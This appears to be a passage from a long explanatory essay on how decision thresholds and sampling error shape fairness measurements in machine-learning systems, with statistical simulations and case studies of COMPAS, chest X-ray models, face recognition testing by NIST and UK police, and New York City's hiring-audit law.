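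The paper also compares its method with two simple fairness rules at a capacity of 25%. One of them, equalized odds, had a recall of 24% to 26%, about what random selection would give, and the paper concludes that strict fairness under a tight limit often cancels out the model's predictions. This doesn't follow, because equalized odds can be satisfied without selecting at random. Random selection puts every group on the diagonal of the ROC plot. If a score is informative within each group, every group's curve rises above the diagonal, and the randomized method of Hardt and colleagues can bring the groups to a shared point above it. The chance-level recall therefore reflects the version of equalized odds used in the comparison more than the criterion itself.

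A more useful result for the bank comes from the COMPAS data, again at a capacity of 25%. Raising the weight on fairness from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average gap from 19.5 to 16.4 points, but recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. Switching from a random forest to gradient boosting reduced the gap by more, from 20.4 to 15.3 points, and raised recall from 27.5% to 31.9%. The study compared only three types of model and didn't search over their settings. A search like Fairband's, with the capacity limit in place of the 5% cap, could look for larger differences of this kind.

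## Simulations of sampling error in fairness comparisons

All these searches rank models by measured gaps. The bank measures each gap on a limited sample of past applicants, and another sample would have given a different number.

Suppose the validation data contain 1,000 repayers from group A, of whom the model approves 750, and 500 from group B, of whom it approves 350. The true positive rates are 75% and 70%, so the measured gap is 5 points. If *a* and *b* are the two rates and *n*_A and *n*_B the numbers of repayers, the standard error of the gap is

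√( *a*(1 − *a*) / *n*_A + *b*(1 − *b*) / *n*_B ).

The standard error is 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from 0.2 to 9.8 points.

Now suppose group B has only 50 repayers, of whom the model approves 35. The measured gap is still 5 points, but the interval runs from −8 to 18. The true gap could be more than three times the measured one, or it could favor group B. Almost all the uncertainty comes from group B, so even unlimited data on group A would shrink the margin of error only from 13.0 points to 12.7.

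### Few people above a high threshold

Suppose the bank raises its threshold until it approves only 5 of group B's 50 repayers, along with 2 of its defaulters. The true positive rate is now 10%, and approving one more repayer would raise it by a fifth, to 12%.

The formula above is unreliable for such small counts. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses the Wilson interval for rates like these. Group B's true positive rate has a Wilson interval of 4% to 21%. If group A's rate is 20%, the ratio of B's rate to A's could be anywhere from about one fifth to slightly above one. Precision is even less certain, because it depends only on the seven people approved. Its measured value is 71%, with an interval of 36% to 92%.

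A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to early warning systems, drew 5,000 such samples for each measure. It reported the intervals for people of unknown gender because the test data included only 42 of them. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small groups. If a group has four repayers and the model approves all four, every new sample also has an approval rate of 100% for repayers, so the interval has zero width.

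Large public data sets leave considerable uncertainty too. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) reports gaps in true positive rates at a threshold of one half. The gap between men and women in the Adult income data was 12.2 points, with an interval of 8.2 to 16.2. The gap between white and other law students in bar exam data was also 12.2 points, with an interval of 10.0 to 14.4. Adult's interval is probably wider because positives are rarer in that data set.

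These intervals describe one fixed model. A bank that often retrains its model also has to account for random variation in the training data. In simulations by Rudoler and colleagues, fixed-model intervals were accurate for the model's own gap but could badly miss the gap in the underlying population. For decisions at a threshold, their intervals cover the population gap only if errors in the estimated probabilities rarely change decisions near the threshold. They did not verify this condition for either data set.

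### Why the largest gap tends to be too large

Suppose ten groups each have 50 repayers and the same true positive rate, 70%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the highest and lowest will typically differ by about 20 points by chance alone. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups, including those in open-source tools, exaggerate the differences because the summaries don't account for this uncertainty.

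Searching for the worst threshold has a similar effect. If group A has 1,000 repayers, group B has 50, and their true score distributions are identical, the largest measured gap over all thresholds averages about 12 points. With 500 repayers in group B, it averages about 5. A developer who limits the worst gap to 5 points would therefore often reject a model with no true gap.

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, has this problem as well. When the true curves are the same, chance can only push the measured curves apart. Borchers and Baker simulated the size of the effect in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*:

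1. Generate one predictor for two equally large groups, with half of each group positive and a true AUC of 0.8 in both.
2. Train a logistic regression on 80% of the cases.
3. Calculate ABROCA on the other 20%.
4. Repeat 1,000 times for each sample size.

The true ABROCA was always zero, but the median simulated value was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 test cases, 95% of the simulated values were at least 0.03, so even an unusually low result would have suggested some unfairness.

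The simulations also covered data in which one group, one outcome or both made up 90% of cases. Imbalance made the ABROCA values that arose by chance larger and more variable. These values were highest when both group and outcome were imbalanced, as they usually are for a lender with few defaults and a small minority group.

### Testing whether an ABROCA value is more than chance

Borchers proposed a significance test in 2025. It repeatedly shuffles the group labels to remove any link between group and score, and calculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the value for the original labels. The test doesn't assume a distribution for ABROCA, which is useful because none of the standard distributions he tried fitted it.

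The test misses many real differences. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With 1,000 test cases split equally between the groups, the test reached 80% power only when the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. When they differed by 0.05, it often needed well over 2,000 cases to reach 80% power. When 90% of cases belonged to one group or had the same outcome, power remained low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1.

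Both studies simulate groups whose true ROC curves don't cross, so they don't show how well ABROCA detects crossing curves, which is the case Gardner and colleagues designed it for.

A test at one threshold also needs a lot of data. A bank would need about 1,250 repayers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true positive rates of 75% and 70%. With 500 in each, it would miss the gap more than half the time. "No significant difference" is therefore poor evidence of fairness unless the developer also reports what size of gap the test could have detected.

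### The fairest model is partly the luckiest

Suppose a search tries 200 configurations, all with a true gap of 10 points, and measures each gap with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about 3 points. The developer will think the search has removed most of the gap, although the true gap is still 10 points.

Real errors are correlated, because the developer tests every model on the same people. An error that affects all the models equally doesn't change their ranking. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 200 models, the smallest measured gap averages 6.6 points, still well below the true gap of 10.

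The true gaps usually differ too, so the winner's lead comes partly from a smaller true gap and partly from luck. If the true gaps vary about as much as the model-specific errors, roughly half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average configuration is real. In the Fairband experiments, fairness fell from validation to test data, which fits this pattern.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show how misleading a lucky result can be. They trained four types of model to equalize selection rates between men and women, using ten random train-test splits of Boston mortgage data. The table compares each model's average gap in selection rates with its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

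| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on that split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a factor of about two, but looked the fairest on that split. On the German credit data, its gap averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 on its best split. Each split also involved retraining, so these swings reflect chance in both training and testing. Black and colleagues named the problem after p-hacking, the practice of analysing data in many ways until a result looks significant. They note that a developer can do it by accident, and recommend choosing the fairness tests in advance and documenting every analysis.

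A longer search increases the role of luck while adding less and less real improvement. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that retrain a model repeatedly and keep the version with the smallest measured gap in selection rates. In tests on credit and housing data, each further model added only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases the gain was extremely small after fewer than 10. The paper gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the likely gain from another round of training, which a firm can use to justify stopping. The method can also cover a random search over hyperparameters.

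### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The threshold has its own sampling error. In the earlier two-model example, Model 1 reached 75% precision at a threshold of 0.70, where it approved 267 of the 2,000 past applicants. With so few approvals, measured precision has a margin of error of about 5 points. Near 0.70, precision rises by about 2.5 points for each 0.01 added to the threshold, so the bank's threshold could easily fall anywhere from 0.68 to 0.72 by chance. Model 1's true gap is 18 points at 0.68 and 22 points at 0.72.

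Because the bank chooses the lowest threshold that meets its requirement, it also tends to choose one where luck has raised the measured precision. Precision on new applicants will therefore usually be a little below 75%.

The standard remedy is to use separate data for choosing the model, setting the threshold and testing the result. The final test is unbiased provided that the developer doesn't choose another model after seeing the result. But splitting the data into three equal parts makes every margin of error √3, or about 1.7, times as large. The table shows the effect on the gap from the start of this section.

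| Repayers in group B | Margin of error, all data in one test | Margin of error, one third of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.8 points | ±8.4 points |
| 50 | ±13.0 | ±22.5 |

With 50 repayers from group B, an equal three-way split leaves about 17 for the final test, which can then detect only a very large gap. The bank could instead divide the data unequally. A threshold that applies to everyone depends on all applicants' scores, so the bank could set it using relatively few people from group B, weighted to represent their share of applicants, and keep the rest for choosing and testing the model.

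Another option is cross-validation, which uses each person for testing in turn but requires more training. *FairPrep* (2019), which found that fairness results varied greatly between random splits, points out that cross-validation also measures this variability. To remove the selection bias, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure in each round, including the search and the choice of threshold. The result then describes the procedure rather than the one model the bank will use.

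Setting a separate threshold for each group takes even more data, because each threshold depends on that group's data alone. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* set such thresholds on a quarter of its data. When a group had only positives or only negatives in that quarter, the audit had to merge it with the largest suitable group. The audit also left out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which on average excluded about 6 of the 18 combinations of race and sex. Leaving out a group avoids publishing a noisy number, but readers then can't tell how the model treats that group.

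### Real harm or a different operating point?

The same audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model on four prediction tasks from US census data, and used a fixed rule to recommend one. With a different random seed, which changed the sampled people as well as other random steps, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons, and an organisation that ran the audit only once could not have detected this.

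The audit also checked whether methods that narrowed the gap by race or by sex harmed combinations of the two. It flagged a case if the gap among these combinations grew by at least 1 point or if accuracy in the worst-off combination fell by at least half a point. It flagged 94.2% of cases that used separate thresholds. But it also flagged 55.0% of comparisons between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, so a rerun alone would produce much of the apparent harm.

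Some of the rest comes from the operating point, because the separate thresholds were chosen to maximize balanced accuracy rather than accuracy. When an appendix repeats the check with balanced accuracy, the share of flagged cases falls from 94.2% to 74.6%, compared with 50.2% for ordinary reruns, and the median loss in the flagged cases falls from 12.3 to 6.0 points. Balanced accuracy also fell less for the worst-off combination (3.2 points) than for the whole population (5.7 points). The audit concludes that separate thresholds made predictions worse for everyone rather than shifting harm onto one subgroup.

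This check is useful, but it does not completely remove the effect of the operating point, because balanced accuracy changes with the threshold, although the audit describes it as invariant. In the earlier calibrated example, group A's balanced accuracy is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 71% at 0.7, with the same model and the same people. A stricter check would move the ordinary model's single threshold until that model selected the same share of people as the adjusted model, then compare the two.

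### Thousands of reasonable choices

Thresholds and random splits are only two of the choices that affect a fairness result. In *One Model Many Scores* (2024), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern adapted a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of plausible choices and reports all the results. Their models predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine design choices, including the type of model, the treatment of age and income, and the threshold, which gave 61,440 combinations. They measured departure from equalized odds as the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two racial groups.

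The results covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and models with similar performance often had very different gaps. The choice of threshold explained 8% of the variation on its own. Its interaction with how the researchers split the data, for example whether they kept the share of insured people equal in the training and test sets, explained another 31%. Treating the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured gave the least fair models when they kept that share equal, but the fairest models on average with every other way of splitting the data.

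The splitting method alone explained a further 38%, which surprised Simson and colleagues. Sampling error is a likely reason. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a group with one positive in the test set has a true positive rate of either 0% or 100%. The largest gap can then depend on which few people land in the test set. Five repeats with new random seeds ranked the choices similarly, but this doesn't rule out chance, because the split could matter just as much each time while favoring different models.

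Simson and colleagues then evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying which groups they compared, whether they excluded small groups, and whether they used all the test data or a subset, such as Los Angeles residents. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9.

For one model with a typical amount of variation, the gap was 0.64 when every racial group was compared separately and 0.02 when white people were compared with everyone else. Neither number is clearly right, because the larger may depend on a handful of people and combining groups may hide serious differences among them. To tell which is right, a reader would need the number of positives and negatives in each group and a confidence interval for each rate.

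## Thresholds in deployed systems and in official fairness tests

Simson and colleagues could rerun their analysis thousands of times because they had the data. People outside a deployed system usually see only one result, at a threshold someone else chose. COMPAS is a partial exception, because its scores for one Florida county are public.

### COMPAS at two cut-offs

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. Its main comparison covered 7,214 defendants and counted every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* justifies this cut-off with Northpointe's guide, which says that medium and high scores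 "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones.

Northpointe objected that this cut-off inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the disparity was "starker" when only high scores counted. These are the shares of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS rated as risky:

| What counts as risky | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference | Ratio |
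|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 45% | 23% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| High score only | 16% | 5% | 11 points | About 3 |

The finding holds at both cut-offs, as Chouldechova's analysis of the same county would suggest. But the disparity is "starker" at the stricter cut-off only as a ratio. In percentage points, it roughly halves. Both rows matter for a court that releases low scorers, supervises medium scorers and detains high scorers, because it uses both cut-offs.

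Northpointe also defended COMPAS with measures that cover all of the score's thresholds. In its study, the score ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with a concordance (a measure similar to AUC) of 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower but also nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.3%. Northpointe also presented similar ROC curves for the two groups. ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed the curves, even though the score takes only ten values, and that the smoothing hid differences between them.

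Northpointe's and ProPublica's numbers are compatible even without that objection. At the lower cut-off, white defendants had a false positive rate of 23% and a true positive rate of 52%, and Black defendants had rates of 45% and 72%. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves with equal spread, these rates imply an AUC of 0.71 for white defendants and 0.69 for Black defendants. The two groups are therefore at different points on almost the same ROC curve. The score ranked people about equally well within each race, as Northpointe said, but using one cut-off produced very different error rates, as ProPublica said. Kallus and Zhou's comparisons across races, described earlier, showed a similar disparity.

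A flaw in the data has only a limited effect on the dispute. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in applying the two-year follow-up rule left too many reoffenders in the data set. Correcting it lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, but if they stay the same, precision at the lower cut-off falls from 61% to about 52%.

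### Chest X-rays and the meaning of a shared threshold

The medical dispute concerns research models rather than a product in use. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three chest X-ray data sets and studied the label "no finding", meaning that an image shows no disease. A false positive therefore occurs when a model labels a sick patient healthy. The models made this error more often for historically underserved groups, and the researchers concluded that AI could reproduce or amplify underdiagnosis. They used a single threshold, chosen to work best for the whole patient population.

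In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that a single threshold is expected to produce unequal rates when groups differ in age and health. In one of the data sets, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40.

To calculate how much this could matter, we can assume that X-rays provide equally good evidence of disease at any age, and that the evidence for sick and healthy patients follows bell curves two standard deviations apart. We can also assume that the model roughly estimates a patient's age, as it might from the image, and correctly accounts for how common a clear X-ray is at that age. Its scores are then calibrated in both age groups.

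| Shared threshold | Sick patients called healthy, over 40 / under 40 | Healthy patients called healthy, over 40 / under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% / 11% | 61% / 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% / 4.8% | 44% / 63% |

The model misses disease more often in younger women at both thresholds, even though it uses the evidence perfectly. Both error rates shift together. Bernhardt and colleagues say this resembles the pattern in the original study. Keeping the threshold at 0.3 for older women and raising it to 0.54 for younger women would make both rates equal.

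Separate thresholds can't repair wrong labels, however. Suppose 100 patients in one group are sick, but their doctors missed the disease in 20 of them. When tested against the doctors' labels, a model that detects all 100 cases appears to make 20 errors, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes gets a perfect result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their test data at random from the same source as their training data, so Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the test could make a fair model look biased and a biased one look fair. They recommend relabelling the images in that case. The labels were also noisy, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. In one check against radiologists' annotations, the "no finding" labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.76.

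The reply acknowledges that it doesn't show the original models were fair. It also doesn't recalculate the disparities at other thresholds, so it explains why a gap could appear without measuring how much of the gap the threshold caused. A missed disease may harm a patient equally whatever the cause, as the reply acknowledges, but the cause still matters to a hospital that wants to fix the problem, because changing the threshold takes much less work than relabelling thousands of images.

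*Nature Medicine* published a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), alongside the first. How to measure bias in medical images has remained an open question since. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* describes later guidance from an international team on pitfalls in choosing images, defining demographic groups and carrying out the statistical evaluation.

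### Face recognition at one strict threshold

A face recognition algorithm compares two photos and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a set threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photos of two different people score above the threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* compares false match rates by age, sex and region of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall, and applies it to every group. For missed matches, it uses a stricter threshold that allows 1 false match in 100,000. Because the thresholds differ, a reader can't combine the two sets of results to see both kinds of error an algorithm would make at either threshold.

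NIST explains that false match rates differ when an algorithm gives one group's comparisons higher scores than another's. Underrepresentation in the training photos can cause this. At very strict thresholds, even a small difference in scores has a large effect on the ratio between the groups' false match rates. Suppose the scores for comparisons between different people follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, but group B's average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold that gives group A a false match rate of 1% gives group B a rate of 3.4%. At a stricter threshold, where group A has 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons, group B has about 22. The ratio between the two rates rises from about 3 to 7, while the difference shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to 0.02.

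Much larger ratios occur when a system searches for one face in a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. This rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return somebody.

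Some of the first ratio comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. If most false matches are between people from the same group, an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances of a false match as an Eastern European woman. That leaves a factor of roughly 60 attributable to the algorithm. West African women are the smallest group in the database (10,675), so the same calculation raises their factor from 19 to about 50. These are rough estimates, and NIST warns that its search results don't carry over directly to other databases.

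Operators use one threshold for all groups because, according to NIST, a system usually can't adjust itself to the person in the photo. They typically choose that threshold to meet a security target or to limit how many possible matches staff must review.

The direction of a gap can also change with the threshold. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a defence of facial recognition by the think tank ITIF, used NIST's 2019 data. It reported that at least six highly accurate search algorithms had a higher false positive rate for Black men than white men at one threshold and a lower rate at another. ITIF argued more broadly that the best algorithms show little demographic difference, but testing these six at only one threshold could have led to the wrong conclusion about which group was disadvantaged.

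### A police threshold that moved

British police search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database to identify suspects from images such as CCTV footage. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's algorithm with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photos. The report is unusually useful because it gives error rates by group at five thresholds.

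| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| False positive rate, white women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| False positive rate, white men | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| True positive rate, Asian people | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
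| True positive rate, Black people | 86.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

At a threshold of 0.90, false positives disappear, but the true positive rate is highest for Asian people, lower for white people, and lowest for Black people. At 0.80, the true positive rates are almost equal, but the false positive rates are far apart. An auditor who checked only true positive rates at 0.80, or only false positive rates at 0.90, would have found almost no disparity.

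The laboratory tested whether differences in true positives were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.90, and differences in false positives at 0.80. It chose these thresholds because they were within the range police use and the differences there were large enough to study. This is a sensible way to detect a problem, but police may use a different threshold.

The false match rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70. The difference between the two rates rises from 10 to 57 percentage points as the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The ratio of 100 is very uncertain, because the white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points and probably reflects a single false match.

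Police have already changed this threshold once because of bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

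Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the true positive rate only from 99% to 92%, which suggests that many of the lost matches were false. But the volunteers' photos were generally good. Correct matches from blurred CCTV images may score lower, so raising the threshold may remove more of them.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), however, the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the true positive rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps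 in false positive rates are large. The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

The size of the database matters as well as the threshold. NIST gives a formula for systems that compare a photo with every photo in the database separately. If each comparison has a probability *q* of a false match, a search of *N* photos has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

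If the threshold stays fixed, a false positive rate of 1% in searches of 180,000 photos would become about 65% in searches of 19 million similar photos. A fairness test on a smaller database than the one police search can therefore measure a different operating point, even when it uses their threshold.

In these searches, a false match mainly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate when the person in the photo wasn't in the database. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches from each group, the top candidate was a Black woman in 20% of searches and a white man in 13%. At a threshold of 0.70, only 34% of searches returned anyone, and the top candidate was a Black woman in 37% of those and a white man in 4%. The threshold therefore reduced wrong top matches to Black women from 20% to about 13%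 of all searches, and those to white men from 13% to about 1%, which raised the ratio between the two groups from 1.5 to about 9.

The mix of people police search for can matter even more. If searches matched the demographics of recent arrests, white men would make up 29% of top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, and Black women 9%.

In December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that can be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation" and was due for operational testing early in 2026. Police would still have to choose one of those settings and keep to it.

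### When a test finds no significant difference

Police also use live systems that scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such system with a watchlist of 18,000 people and found it equitable at thresholds of 63 and 55 but not at 50. At 50, false positive rates differed significantly between groups, and the worst-affected group had more than 1 false alert per 1,000 people, the level police guidance suggests staying below. Some police deployments have used 55.

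The result at 55 is weak evidence of fairness because only three volunteers triggered a false alert at that threshold, even with a watchlist of 180,000. That is too few to reveal a difference between groups. The system found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but this 8-point gap was not statistically significant either. Under the laboratory's criteria, a difference counts against a system only if it is significant, so a smaller test would make a system more likely to pass. The laboratory reduced this problem for false alerts by testing with a much larger watchlist than police would use.

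An earlier test of a different live system showed a similar pattern. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Between 0.60 and 0.62 there were eight, with no significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than Asian or white people had a false positive. The absence of false positives at the strictest thresholds doesn't show that the algorithm treats groups alike, so police can't assume that the finding still applies at a lower threshold.

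### New York City's median-score test

New York City sets the threshold for the fairness test required by its Local Law 144. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have had an independent bias audit within the previous year and to publish a summary. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that scores above the median for the whole sample, whatever cut-off the employer uses. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share.

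Suppose a tool scores people as in the earlier example, with group A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and group B from 0.25 to 0.75. Half of each group scores above the overall median of 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1, the best possible result. But if an employer interviews only people who score above 0.7, it will interview 30% of group A and 10% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33.

The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but US employers often use 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on hiring. By that standard, this tool passes at cut-offs between 0.33 and 0.58, and at cut-offs of 0.2 or lower, where almost everyone gets an interview. If the two groups are the same size, an employer that interviews fewer than 37.5% of applicants fails, and many interview far fewer.

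A tool can also fail the test even though it is fair at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose group A's scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, while 30% of group B scores above 0.7 and the other 70% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. With groups of equal size, the overall median is about 0.42. Above it are 58% of group A and 42% of group B, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.71. At a cut-off of 0.7, both groups have a selection rate of 30%.

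Testing at the median does have practical advantages. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the result, and a company that sells a tool to many employers can test it without knowing their cut-offs. Ratios for the top 10% and top 25% of scores have the same advantages, and an auditor could report them too, using the same data.

Enforcement of the law began in July 2023, but the public record shows little of it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but if those audits measured fairness at the median, applicants would still not know whether a tool is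 fair at the cut-off that decides who gets an interview.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that fairness can change with the threshold in real systems and that organisations do move their thresholds, but they can't show how common the problem is. COMPAS became a public case because Florida's open-records laws gave journalists access to the scores, and the police reversal did because journalists saw internal documents. Systems that come to light in these ways are more likely to be suspected of bias than systems chosen at random.

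Regulators may not see the evidence either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said it learned of the bias in the police algorithm only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

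NIST avoids some of this selection by testing every algorithm that developers submit, but it uses its own photos and thresholds. The fraud study by Cruz and colleagues used a bank's real applications, but its published results cover only one cap on false positives. Estimating how often fairness fails at a new threshold would require scores and thresholds from many operators, including those nobody has accused of bias.

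Operators could supply much of this without publishing personal records. For COMPAS, a table showing the number of reoffenders and non-reoffenders of each race at each of the ten scores would be enough. Anyone could then calculate the error rates at every cut-off. A tool with finer scores would need to combine them into bands, and its operator might have to merge the smallest groups to protect privacy.
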